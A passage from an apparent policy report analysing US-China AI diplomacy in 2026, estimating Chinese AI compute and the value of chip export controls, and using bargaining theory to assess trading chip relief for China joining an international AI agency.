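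Bessent attributed the weak orders to China's wish to build its own chips, which he thinks are probably many years behind. But Beijing would have no need to cap H200 purchases if Chinese companies didn't want the chips. The caps suggest that demand exists and that Beijing is limiting purchases to protect Huawei and other domestic suppliers. American negotiators still have to deal with Beijing, which has now twice responded to an offer of finished American chips by rationing purchases.

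### The return of AI talks in 2026

Anthropic revived official interest in AI talks in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos, a model that had found previously unknown weaknesses in software. It decided not to release the model publicly. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that by early May the two governments were quietly exploring an emergency channel for AI.

On the eve of Trump's visit to Beijing, Singer urged Washington to again refuse to trade chips for safety and to talk only about extreme risks. He argues that China has changed since Geneva. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, has built its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said its results resembled his company's. If Chinese experts already fear the same dangers, the United States does not have to offer chips to get their attention. Seth Center, who led the State Department's side in Geneva, says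 in an interview in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that China's leaders now speak a little more openly about risk. He also warns that Beijing may see American anxiety about AI as a chance to promote its own models worldwide while the United States hesitates.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May and, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Bessent said the countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and on 19 May China's Foreign Ministry confirmed plans for an intergovernmental dialogue. Stan reports that the leaders signed nothing, although some news aggregators have since described a signed AI pact. According to Reuters, the two sides never formalised the forum. In July, Reuters, as relayed by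 Asia Times (2026), still described the talks planned for September as the first official AI dialogue under Trump.

Chinese institutions also failed to get access to American models. Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. In June the US government ordered the company to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a version with more safeguards, though it later lifted the restriction on Fable. Chinese banks and power companies could use such a model to find weaknesses in their own systems, so access might have served as a concession in place of chips. But MacCarthy and Schonander consider offering access too politically toxic in Washington even to put on the agenda.

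They would keep any exchange of concessions out of the dialogue, which would follow Sheehan's model of safety work in parallel. They add that Washington should not use the talks to hold back Chinese AI or to press Chinese companies to stop publishing their models, a condition American hawks may like less. Without it, Beijing would have good reason to treat safety talks as a second set of export controls. Sullivan says Chinese officials already see a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability.

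The September talks largely followed this separation. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on 20 September, during consultations on economic and trade issues, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, who attended, said nobody brought up export controls in the AI discussion and that the American side had taken all controls that concern national security "off the table".

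Xi arrived in Washington that week. Huang and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, sat at the head table of the state dinner, but neither government mentioned their chips in its account of the summit. China's Foreign Ministry listed eight results, including the AI dialogue. The Korea Times reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution found the omission strange because Xi had regularly raised the controls with Biden.

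The summit set up the dialogue alongside the incident channel, and the White House said the dialogue would meet again by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). CBS News reports that the leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Neither government announced a change to the chip controls in exchange.

### The November rule and the Shenzhen summit

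The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its remote access rule on 16 November, two days before Trump landed in Shenzhen. Bessent had planned to use the visit to advance the new dialogue. He wanted the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models and to keep human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

Beijing did not withdraw its cooperation on AI, though this was an obvious moment to do so if that cooperation had depended on chips. In its account of the leaders' meeting on 19 November, Beijing promised more cooperation on AI, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). The next day Bessent described the oral understanding on military AI and said it was unrelated to the competition over AI, in which he still wanted American laboratories to keep their lead.

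Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump and Xi did not resolve their disagreements over AI chips and export controls. A meeting that included Russian President Vladimir Putin produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

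China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, saying that the new rule violated the understandings between the two leaders. Beijing could have retaliated by letting the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony end on 27 November as scheduled. On 24 November it instead extended the suspension, but only to 10 January 2027, when other parts of the truce expire. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that this lets Beijing keep a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington's next move on chips goes further.

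Several things may explain this restraint. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, said Beijing was being patient because US agencies behave differently from one another. Nvidia had also just reinstated Huang, one of the strongest American advocates of chip sales to China, after Trump lobbied for his return. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thinks Trump's support for Huang reassured the Chinese, although he believes they had probably planned the extension earlier.

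Six days later, Beijing announced export controls, effective 29 December, on certain legged robots and their parts. The Commerce Ministry cited military uses and non-proliferation, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026). The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) describes the step as tit-for-tat after American restrictions on foreign robots in July. Chinese firms shipped 97 percent of the world's humanoid robots in the first three quarters of 2026, so the controls could give Beijing some leverage. They could also hurt China's robot industry. The robot maker Unitree earns more than 40 percent of its revenue abroad, according to The Business Times' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026).

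On the same day, three US agencies warned American companies about growing legal risks in China. Mediafax's *Confiscări de active, urmăriri penale și interdicții de călătorie* cites a former senior Trump official who told Reuters that the warning was meant to give Washington leverage against China's hold on critical minerals. Both governments thus seemed to be building leverage. As of early December, Trump and Xi had not yet held their next meeting, which *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026) dates to 14 and 15 December, alongside the G20 summit in Florida. The truce measures lapse less than four weeks after that meeting, so trade will probably crowd out any larger question about AI.

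### How well the pattern holds

Either government may have made secret offers that break this pattern. Governments rarely publish what their envoys propose in private, and nearly everything known about the linkage in Geneva comes from the American side. But officials from both administrations have talked freely to reporters about these negotiations, and none has described a specific exchange of chips for AI commitments.

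A tacit exchange is harder to rule out. Trump approved the H200 five months before Beijing agreed to AI talks, and a softer chip policy may have made Chinese officials more willing to meet. But other evidence counts against an exchange. Beijing rationed the H200s, which would be surprising if it saw them as a concession. It also kept cooperating on AI in November, three days after Washington tightened the controls, and it did not withdraw its nuclear statement after the December 2024 restrictions.

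Separate negotiating teams also do not explain why the two governments made no such trade in 2026. The delegates in Geneva had no authority over tariffs or rare earths, but Bessent and He dealt with both trade and AI in the same consultations, so they could have linked the two subjects and chose not to.

The exchanges for minerals are also a weaker precedent than they appear, because Washington gave up controls it had only just imposed. The software curbs lasted about five weeks, the Affiliates Rule about six weeks and the H20 ban three months. China's October controls on rare earths were three weeks old when it agreed to suspend them. In each case the two sides mostly returned to where they had stood earlier in the year. The H200 decision was the only major relaxation of the older controls, which date from 2022, and Washington made it in exchange for money.

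An AI agency would require a different kind of bargain, in which the United States relaxes export controls it has kept for years and China accepts obligations it has never had. Washington has never offered such an exchange, so the record since 2024 shows neither a deal nor a Chinese refusal. The record does show that the two governments can quickly link unrelated issues when each can hurt the other and can see whether the other complies.

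The United States and China held talks, set up an incident channel and made two statements on military AI without any US concession on chips. If an administration now offered chips for more of the same, Beijing would learn to demand them for cooperation it had previously given without them.

### Why Beijing went quiet about chips

The Americans had ruled the subject out before Geneva, and the Chinese delegates raised it there anyway. The same refusal is therefore not enough to explain China's silence in September, and something else must have changed in Beijing.

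Chan thinks the reason is confidence. The controls surprised China in 2022, and since then it has made real progress on a domestic supply chain for advanced chips. Asia Times reports a similar view among Chinese commentators, who expect further restrictions to speed up self-sufficiency. The limits on H200 purchases fit this explanation, but other evidence does not. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that the heads of leading Chinese laboratories complain openly about their shortage of computing power, and that some say they may never catch up. A fully confident government would also have had less reason to protest about rented chips in November.

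Beijing may instead want relief but be unwilling to ask for it. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told The Korea Times that neither government will acknowledge progress on these issues because powerful groups at home would treat it as a concession. In China those groups want self-reliance, and a public request for American chips would embarrass them. Washington could also learn from a request which items to demand concessions for. In 2025 Chinese officials reportedly raised the issue of memory chips through experts in Washington rather than in a public statement, which fits this account well. If this explanation is right, China's public silence is weak evidence of how much it would concede for the right item.

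The third possibility is that Beijing is satisfied with the truce. It can accept the existing controls as long as Washington adds no more, and it does not want to reopen a settlement that also holds down tariffs. Xi also has reason to want calm before a major Communist Party congress in 2027. Triolo says that Chinese officials regard any new control as a breach of the Busan agreement and would retaliate strongly. Beijing, which had ignored the old controls in September, did call the new one a violation in November, but it then held back from retaliating over minerals so that the truce would survive.

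China's satisfaction with the truce best explains this sequence, although confidence in its domestic chips probably makes the truce easier to accept. The explanation matters to American negotiators because it affects which offer might work. If China wants memory but will not ask for it, it might respond to a private offer. But if it mainly wants the restrictions to stop growing, it might value a binding promise of no new controls more than another licence for H200s. No US administration has yet offered such a promise in return for anything to do with AI governance.

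## Estimating what the controls are worth to China

To judge what relaxing its chip controls would be worth to China, the US would have to estimate four quantities: how much compute China has, how much it would have without the controls, how much capability the difference would add, and how fast Chinese production will shrink the difference. Public estimates exist for each, but people often use an estimate of one as evidence about another. For example, Chinese firms' share of the AI chips sold in China can rise simply because Beijing turns American chips away, even if the country ends up with less compute.

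Most analysts count compute in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak rate of eight-bit operations by the H100's, so an H200 counts as one and Nvidia's B200 as more than two. The unit doesn't account for memory, so it is a poor guide to some chips. The H20 has only about 15 percent of the H200's processing power, but it may run trained models better than an H100, as the newsletter ChinaTalk notes in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*.

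### The compute China has

In April 2026, ChinaTalk added up the AI chips that Chinese companies get through each channel and estimated a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Channel | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Sales in China of each Nvidia and AMD model |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | Simulation based on reported cases and an earlier estimate for 2024 |
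| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | Company shipments, mostly Huawei's |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | Simulation based on known overseas clusters, with an allowance for unknown ones |

A second writer for ChinaTalk instead estimated how much compute Chinese companies need to train and serve their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two writers compared results only after finishing their estimates, but the second admits to a good deal of guesswork, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears.

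By October, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, put the total at 4.6 million and forecast 8.8 million for the end of 2027, according to ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). IFP expected Chinese companies to rent 2.8 million of those abroad, nearly a third, up from about 1 million this year. About 65 percent of the total would be on American-designed chips. IFP published this before the remote access rule, which restricts renting abroad, the channel IFP expected to grow most.

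Estimates differ partly because analysts include different things. In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated that rented chips make up a fifth of China's compute but a third of the compute that can train the most advanced models, because rented chips are in larger clusters. The rented chips in that third amount to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If they are also the fifth of China's total compute, the total is about 6 million, so ChinaTalk and IFP still disagree about how much compute China has.

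Estimates of smuggling differ for a similar reason. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. IFP's more recent estimate is a fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, but unlike Epoch, IFP includes rented chips in China's total compute.

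Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many chips have been smuggled into China. The first started with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that, according to indictments and press investigations, left legitimate supply chains. Epoch adjusted this figure for false allegations and for the roughly three-quarters of smuggling that it assumes goes undetected. The second method multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by the volume a typical seller handles. The methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a combined range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Customs records provide some support for these estimates. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

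China officially counted 2,592 exaflops of computing capacity at the end of September 2026, up 146 percent in a year, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ* (2026). An exaflop is 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. The total equals about 2.6 million H100s if it measures sixteen-bit operations, or 1.3 million if it measures eight-bit ones. Both estimates are well below IFP's figure, perhaps because official statistics leave out smuggled chips and chips in other countries.

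### What China would have without the controls

Nobody can observe what the controls are worth to China, but unfilled orders give some idea. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. ChinaTalk reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security returned the applications without acting on them. Those chips alone would have increased IFP's total by 24 percent. Chinese companies overall will get up to 3.5 million AI chips this year and want far more than 5 million, according to the Financial Times, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. But buyers who expect rationing tend to order more than they need. Chinese customers have ordered over 6 million of one permitted Nvidia card, at least twice what Nvidia could make in 2027.

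A lack of money would limit Chinese chip purchases even if Washington lifted every control. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the largest American cloud companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026, compared with $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts. Kyle Chan of Brookings told a congressional committee in April that both the controls and a lack of capital hold back Chinese laboratories, especially startups. But the Chinese investment figure partly reflects the controls, since companies that cannot get chips have less to spend money on.

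Buildings and power would probably be less of a constraint. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States, a much smaller gap than in chips.

This evidence supports only a guess. Full relief from the controls might double China's compute over a few years, and the next step assumes that doubling.

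### What the difference would buy

Analysts agree more closely on how far Chinese models lag than on how much compute China has. IFP puts the lag at six and a half months, and McGuire put it at eight. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Epoch found a gap of six to seven months between Chinese developer Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It also cites Mozilla's estimate of three to six months, but that was for open-weight models from any country. The article suggests that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months.

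These lags are surprisingly short given the difference in compute. The United States has roughly 16 times as much as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Heffernan reports IFP's explanation that a sixteenfold advantage in training compute should give a lead of about 13 months, but Chinese developers make up about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Beijing rejects the accusation that its companies do this maliciously.

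IFP's figures yield a rough exchange rate between compute and time. Sixteen is four doublings, so one doubling is worth:

13 months ÷ 4 ≈ 3.3 months

If distillation continues to offset half of any disadvantage in compute, doubling compute is worth about 1.6 months. Full relief that doubled China's compute would therefore shorten its lag by 1.6 to 3.3 months. The 1.12 million H200s would have shortened it by two weeks to a month.

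The exchange rate can also test McGuire's claim that much tighter controls could extend the American lead to between 18 and 24 months. Without any American-designed chips, China would have 35 percent of the compute that IFP forecast for 2027, which would add about five months to the lead. Ending distillation would add another six and a half. Together with the present lead, these gains would total 18 months, the bottom of McGuire's range, and achieving them would require near-perfect enforcement on both chips and distillation.

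All of this assumes that the relationship between compute and capability stays the same, and that IFP's ratio is right. That ratio covers only training compute, where American companies are further ahead. The gap in total AI compute is smaller. In April, ChinaTalk found that China had access to more than an eighth of the world's AI compute, which leaves the rest of the world with only about six times as much.

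Measuring China's lag in months also leaves out how widely it can use its models. 80,000 Hours reports that ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week. Serving users takes chips too, so relaxing the controls could be worth a good deal to Chinese companies even if it shortened their best models' lag by only weeks.

### Do the controls bind?

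Chinese executives say that limited computing power is constraining their AI work. Martin Lau, president of Tencent, told analysts that his company would train its models more slowly and delay updates, according to Hindustan Times. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company's shortage of computing power could worsen over the next two years. Lin Feng reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that, according to a person familiar with the developer Moonshot, its major releases, now about six months apart, could be more than a year apart if it lost all overseas compute.

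Zhipu missed a planned November release of GLM-5.5, and a source told Reuters that the new restrictions could delay the model into 2027. The remote access rule can't be the only cause of the delay, because existing operators have until February to comply. Nvidia had already told its cloud partners to give at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese customers, and American developers were blocking distillation.

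Prices are better evidence, since a company has no reason to overpay to make a point. In October, a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips sold for $2.8 million in China, compared with about $600,000 elsewhere, according to Tom's Hardware. That premium of roughly $2.2 million for getting around the controls is hard to explain if they make no difference. But multiplying it by the number of chips China wants would greatly overstate the value of relief, because it comes from a small illegal market for the scarcest chips and includes payment for the smuggler's risk.

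The opposing case relies mainly on efficient Chinese models. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) examined the published code of Hunyuan-Large, which Tencent trained on H20 chips that were legal to export. The model performed about as well as the best open models of its day. Its developers used a "mixture of experts", in which only part of the model works on each piece of text, as well as software that divides a model among many chips, and less precise arithmetic. Gupta and colleagues conclude that better software has eroded the advantage the controls were meant to protect.

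Their case study does show that a limit on each chip's performance did not stop Tencent from training a strong model. It is less useful for judging the effect of withholding American chips altogether, because the H20 is an American chip. Gupta and colleagues also say the H20 has three-quarters of the H100's performance, but its eight-bit processing power is about 15 percent of the H100's.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smugglers get around the controls, better algorithms reduce the need for chips, and countries gain more from spreading AI through the economy than from having the largest model. It concedes that the controls limit Chinese compute, but points out that they did not stop the Chinese developer DeepSeek from releasing a strong and much cheaper model.

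Extra chips still have value when algorithms improve. If a new method lets a laboratory do twice as much with each chip, every additional chip also does twice as much, and American companies can use the method on a far larger stock. Spreading AI through an economy also takes chips. The argument about smuggling is stronger, because leaks reduce what Washington can ask for in return for easing the controls. Legal access would give a company that already has smuggled or rented B300s a lower price, technical support and certainty, but not a new capability. Washington could therefore ask for more if it first enforced its existing rules.

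Chinese chips also perform worse than their ratings suggest. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. But controls push developers to solve such problems. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reports that some Chinese developers had begun training on domestic chips, and suggests that scarcity encouraged many of their innovations.

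### What China can make for itself

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1.5 million of its Ascend chips in 2026, equal in computing power to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output, measured in computing power, is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 percent within Epoch's range of estimates.

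Unlike Epoch's estimate, McGuire's figure of about 2 percent compares all Chinese production with that of all American companies, including AMD and Google. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an earlier analysis from his employer, the Council on Foreign Relations, makes a comparison closer to Epoch's. It assumed that Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026 and still put Huawei's output at 4 percent of Nvidia's, falling to 2 percent in 2027.

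Even Huawei's modest output depends on foreign parts. Epoch worked out which memory Huawei could use for each group of chips:

| Chips made in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|
| 750,000 | Slower memory of another type, probably Chinese |
| 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), from stockpiles or smuggled in 2025 |
| 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 80,000 | Other smuggled HBM |

Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the December 2024 controls, and Epoch expects that stock to run out this year. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has started producing a type of HBM that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

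Processor supply is probably a looser limit. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's processors, could produce tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. That may be too optimistic, since phones need the same capacity. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* describes processors, HBM and advanced packaging as severely constrained.

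Market shares give a very different impression. The research firm IDC found that 1.65 million of the 4 million cards sold in China in 2025, or 41 percent, were Chinese, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market*. In December 2025, TrendForce's *China’s CSPs and OEMs likely to Actively Procure H200* (2025) projected 50 percent for 2026. By August, Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA and AMD Could Fall to 10% of China AI Chip Market* was reporting a forecast of about 90 percent for the same year, which the bank UBS expects only in 2028. The forecasts for 2026 conflict partly because TrendForce had expected Chinese companies to buy the H200 eagerly, but Beijing limited purchases.

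These shares are consistent with the low estimates of Chinese compute. IDC counts a Huawei card and an Nvidia card as one each, but Huawei's newest chip has only about a seventh of the rated performance of Nvidia's B300. Sales within China also exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Domestic suppliers could therefore dominate the Chinese market while most of the country's compute still came from American designs.

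### A worked example: 100,000 H200s

Suppose Washington licensed 100,000 H200s and Beijing let them in. Their total processing performance would be:

100,000 × 15,832 = 1,583,200,000 TPP

That equals 100,000 H100s. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) uses almost the same conversion rate, equating 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 H100s. Whether the shipment looks small or large depends on what it is compared with.

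| Compared with | H100-equivalents | 100,000 H200s as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's output in 2026 | 23,000,000 | 0.4 percent |
| China's total compute in October 2026 | 4,600,000 | 2 percent |
| All Chinese AI chip output in 2026 | about 1,100,000 | 9 percent |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 | 11 percent |
| Huawei's output with Chinese HBM | about 121,000 | 82 percent |

The figure for all Chinese output is rough. It adds the 1.3 million chips that the Financial Times expects from Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon this year, assuming they match the average strength of those companies' earlier models. The last row uses Epoch's figure of 240,000 chips, each with about half the processing power of an H100.

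So the shipment would equal about six weeks of Huawei's production, or nearly ten months of what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM. By the exchange rate above, 2 percent more compute would shorten China's lag by three days at most. But a single company that got all the chips would gain much more than the national average. It could finish a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in Belfield's proposal, in about 29 days if the chips ran at 40 percent of their peak rate.

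### Why memory and machines may be worth more

Imported memory would let Huawei finish chips for which it can already make processors. One version of its newest chip uses 96 gigabytes of HBM. At $15 a gigabyte, a price Epoch AI calls very conservative, the memory for a million of them would cost:

1,000,000 × 96 × $15 = $1.44 billion

If SMIC could supply the processors, the finished chips would equal about 505,000 H100s and raise Huawei's 2026 output by 57 percent. The profits and experience would also go to Huawei and its Chinese suppliers, which is consistent with Beijing's reported 2025 request for memory.

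Epoch also calculated that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply to it in 2028, its output that year would rise from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million, or 11 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch considers smuggling on that scale implausible because the memory would cost over $40 billion. The calculation also gives a rough idea of how much legal imports could raise Huawei's output, although HBM is scarce everywhere and its makers would have to divert it from other customers.

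Chipmaking machines would add no compute in the year they arrived, because factories need time to install them and learn to use them, but their effects would last much longer. SMIC's best process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the process Taiwan's TSMC will use for Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch expects the controls on lithography machines to keep SMIC from printing anything denser than a 5-nanometre equivalent until at least the end of the decade. Better machines would ease that limit and help memory makers, whose production problems Hindustan Times attributes partly to a lack of advanced tools. The machines may be the most valuable item for a government that wants to stop depending on American chips.

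### How quickly each control loses value

A licence for a particular chip loses value fastest, at least relative to the United States. Epoch expects Nvidia to make nearly 100 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, so a shipment of 100,000 H200s would fall from 0.4 percent of Nvidia's annual output to about 0.1 percent. The shipment would still equal about a tenth of what Huawei could make that year with Chinese high-bandwidth memory. By 2030, in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, and the same shipment would equal less than 1 percent of its output. Rented access loses value more slowly because the data centre's owner can install newer chips.

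Relaxing the controls on memory would probably be worth most to China in 2026 and 2027, after its stockpile of foreign memory runs out and before CXMT has expanded. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have access to 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories will supply to Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. After that, Huawei's weak processors limit its output more than memory does, so access to better chipmaking machines would matter more than access to memory.

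Controls on chipmaking machines should last longest. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that China will make large numbers of chips without foreign help in the early 2030s if enforcement stays mediocre, and in the late 2030s if Washington enforces the rules strictly and extends them to key equipment and components. Those dates are guesses, because they depend on technologies that Chinese firms have not yet mastered, but they fit Epoch's view that advanced Chinese lithography will not arrive before 2030.

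Chinese production will therefore eventually reduce the value of the controls, as Hindustan Times also concludes, but their value may rise first. On paper, Nvidia's best chip is about 7 times as powerful as Huawei's today, and Epoch expects the ratio to reach 17.5 next year. Relief from the controls could be worth more to Beijing in 2027 than now if it mainly wants to catch up with the United States. But if it mainly wants enough compute for its own companies and government, each new Chinese factory makes relief less valuable, even while the American lead grows.

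## Testing whether a trade can leave both sides better off

Relief from the chip controls is worth something to China, but a trade is possible only if China values that relief more than it dislikes the agency, and the United States values China's participation more than the controls it gives up. Each side must also believe that the other will keep its part of the bargain once it has what it wanted.

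*An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations* (Tollison and Willett, 1979) distinguishes two reasons for linking issues. The first is to use a strong position on one issue to get one's way on others, which Tollison and Willett thought was happening in most of the prominent cases of their time. President Nixon, for example, was mostly applying pressure when he tied the return of Okinawa to limits on Japanese textile exports, since Tokyo disliked the textile agreement. The second reason, drawn from the economics of exchange, is that governments that care about different things can reach more agreements that benefit all of them if they bargain over several issues together.

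Washington could use the chip controls as a threat or as an offer. If it threatened new controls unless China joined an AI agency, China would be worse off than today whether it joined or refused. If it offered to relax the existing controls in return for China joining, China could refuse and lose nothing. The threat might work faster, but it would give Beijing another reason to stop relying on American suppliers.

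### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and one unit is worth the same to both countries. China loses 40 by joining the agency and gains 60 from relief from the controls. The United States loses 50 by granting that relief and gains 70 from China's participation.

| Agreement | China | United States | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| China joins and gets no relief | −40 | +70 | China refuses |
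| Washington grants relief and China does not join | +60 | −50 | Washington refuses |
| Washington grants relief and China joins | +20 | +20 | Both accept |

Neither government would make its concession alone, but each gains 20 if both do. Washington also doesn't have to offer full relief. If China's benefit and the United States' loss both grow in proportion to the amount of relief, China will join for anything above two-thirds of the package, because it loses 40 by joining and full relief is worth 60 to it. At 80 percent, China's net gain is 8 and the United States' is 30. Negotiators call the range between the two sides' limits the zone of possible agreement, and much of the haggling would be about where in that range to settle.

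The trade can work even if chips are purely a matter of rivalry, so that the United States loses whatever China gains from relief. Washington would then lose 60 from relief instead of 50, but would still gain 10 from the trade. The trade works because the United States gains 30 more from participation than China loses. If Washington valued participation only for the harm it did to China, participation would be worth just the 40 that China loses. The two sides' gains and losses would then add up to zero, and no deal could help both. A trade therefore requires some danger that both governments want to avoid, such as an AI system that escapes human control or helps terrorists design a pathogen.

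China would also reject the offer if it thought it had more than a one-in-three chance of getting the same relief for nothing, because accepting would then add less than 40 to what it already expected to gain.

On these numbers, Washington could also pay China any amount between 40 and 70 to participate. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, describe such transfers and issue linkage as probably the most popular proposals for getting countries to cooperate. Money would add less directly to China's AI capabilities than chips would, but Congress seems unlikely to approve the payment.

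Adding issues can also ruin a bargain. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, used a range of international cases to show that a new issue can create, enlarge or destroy a zone of possible agreement. Suppose Washington also demanded that Chinese companies stop publishing the weights of their models, which would leave China worse off by 25 and the United States better off by 10. China's gain of 20 would become a loss of 5, and it would refuse. The two countries' combined gain would still be 25, but Washington would already have offered all the relief it had and could not compensate China. Sebenius also warns that larger negotiations bring unexpected complications, higher transaction costs and a need for more information. In a trade covering chips, tariffs, minerals and inspections, these burdens could cancel out a gain of only 20.

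### Why chips are an unusual payment

Advanced chips would strengthen China in AI, the field that the agency is supposed to limit, and they could improve its position in the next negotiation. Offering wheat in exchange for a treaty carries less of this risk, because wheat does not make the recipient much better at breaking the treaty.

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) analyses this problem with a model of two states that divide territory. In each period, one state proposes a division, and the other accepts it or goes to war. The more territory a state held in the previous period, the better its chance of winning. A state that gives up land therefore also loses some of its ability to resist the next demand.

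Fearon found that the weaker state usually doesn't fight at once, even though it will grow weaker still if it waits. If the states can divide the territory as finely as they like, and a little more land makes a state only a little stronger, the stronger state can always find a demand small enough that the weaker one would rather give way than go to war. The stronger state then takes the territory a little at a time.

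His formulas show how much the effect on future power slows this process. Suppose that war would cost the weaker state as much as one period's enjoyment of all the territory, and that both states give the next period 0.9 times the weight of the present one. If land had no effect on military strength, the stronger state could demand an extra 10 percent of the territory once and then keep it. If a state's chance of winning equals its share of the land, it can demand only:

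1 × (1 − 0.9)<sup>2</sup> = 0.01, or 1 percent in each period

The weaker state loses over ten periods what it would otherwise have lost at once, because the demands continue past 10 percent until it has nothing left.

In Fearon's model, states fight when a small concession would make one of them suddenly much stronger. His example is strategic territory such as the Golan Heights. The state that gains strength would like to promise not to exploit its new position, but the other state knows it would have every reason to break that promise. Bargaining fails in a similar way if the states can only trade in indivisible pieces and care enough about the future, because giving up even the smallest piece is then too great a loss.

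The United States could sell finished chips to China in small batches and stop after any shipment. A shipment of 100,000 H200s would shorten China's lag by three days at most. Advanced chipmaking machines are riskier to trade because they could eventually let China make its own chips in large numbers and ignore later American offers. A patient US government should therefore be much more willing to trade chips than machines, although China may value the machines most.

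Whether small concessions lead to an endless series of larger ones depends on how strongly resources affect power. In Fearon's model, states settle at a stable division when extra territory adds little to their chance of winning, but if it adds a lot, the side that starts ahead eventually takes everything or nearly everything. The Institute for Progress's figures imply that each doubling of compute adds about the same number of months, so each additional chip adds less than the one before. This suggests a stable outcome. That could change if AI systems did most of the research on their successors, because a small lead in compute might then grow by itself.

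The analogy is imperfect because Fearon's weaker state must either give way or fight a war, while the United States can keep its controls. The United States would also get something in return for its chips, and the agency's limits on training could restrain the power that the chips add. This makes the trade safer than Fearon's concessions as long as China stays in the agency.

### Why China would stay after being paid

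If Washington granted all the relief at once, China could take the 60 and leave, so Washington refuses a deal that would have left both sides 20 better off. Reversing the order doesn't help, because if China joins first and the agency's inspectors learn most of what they need, Washington can withhold the relief and save 50.

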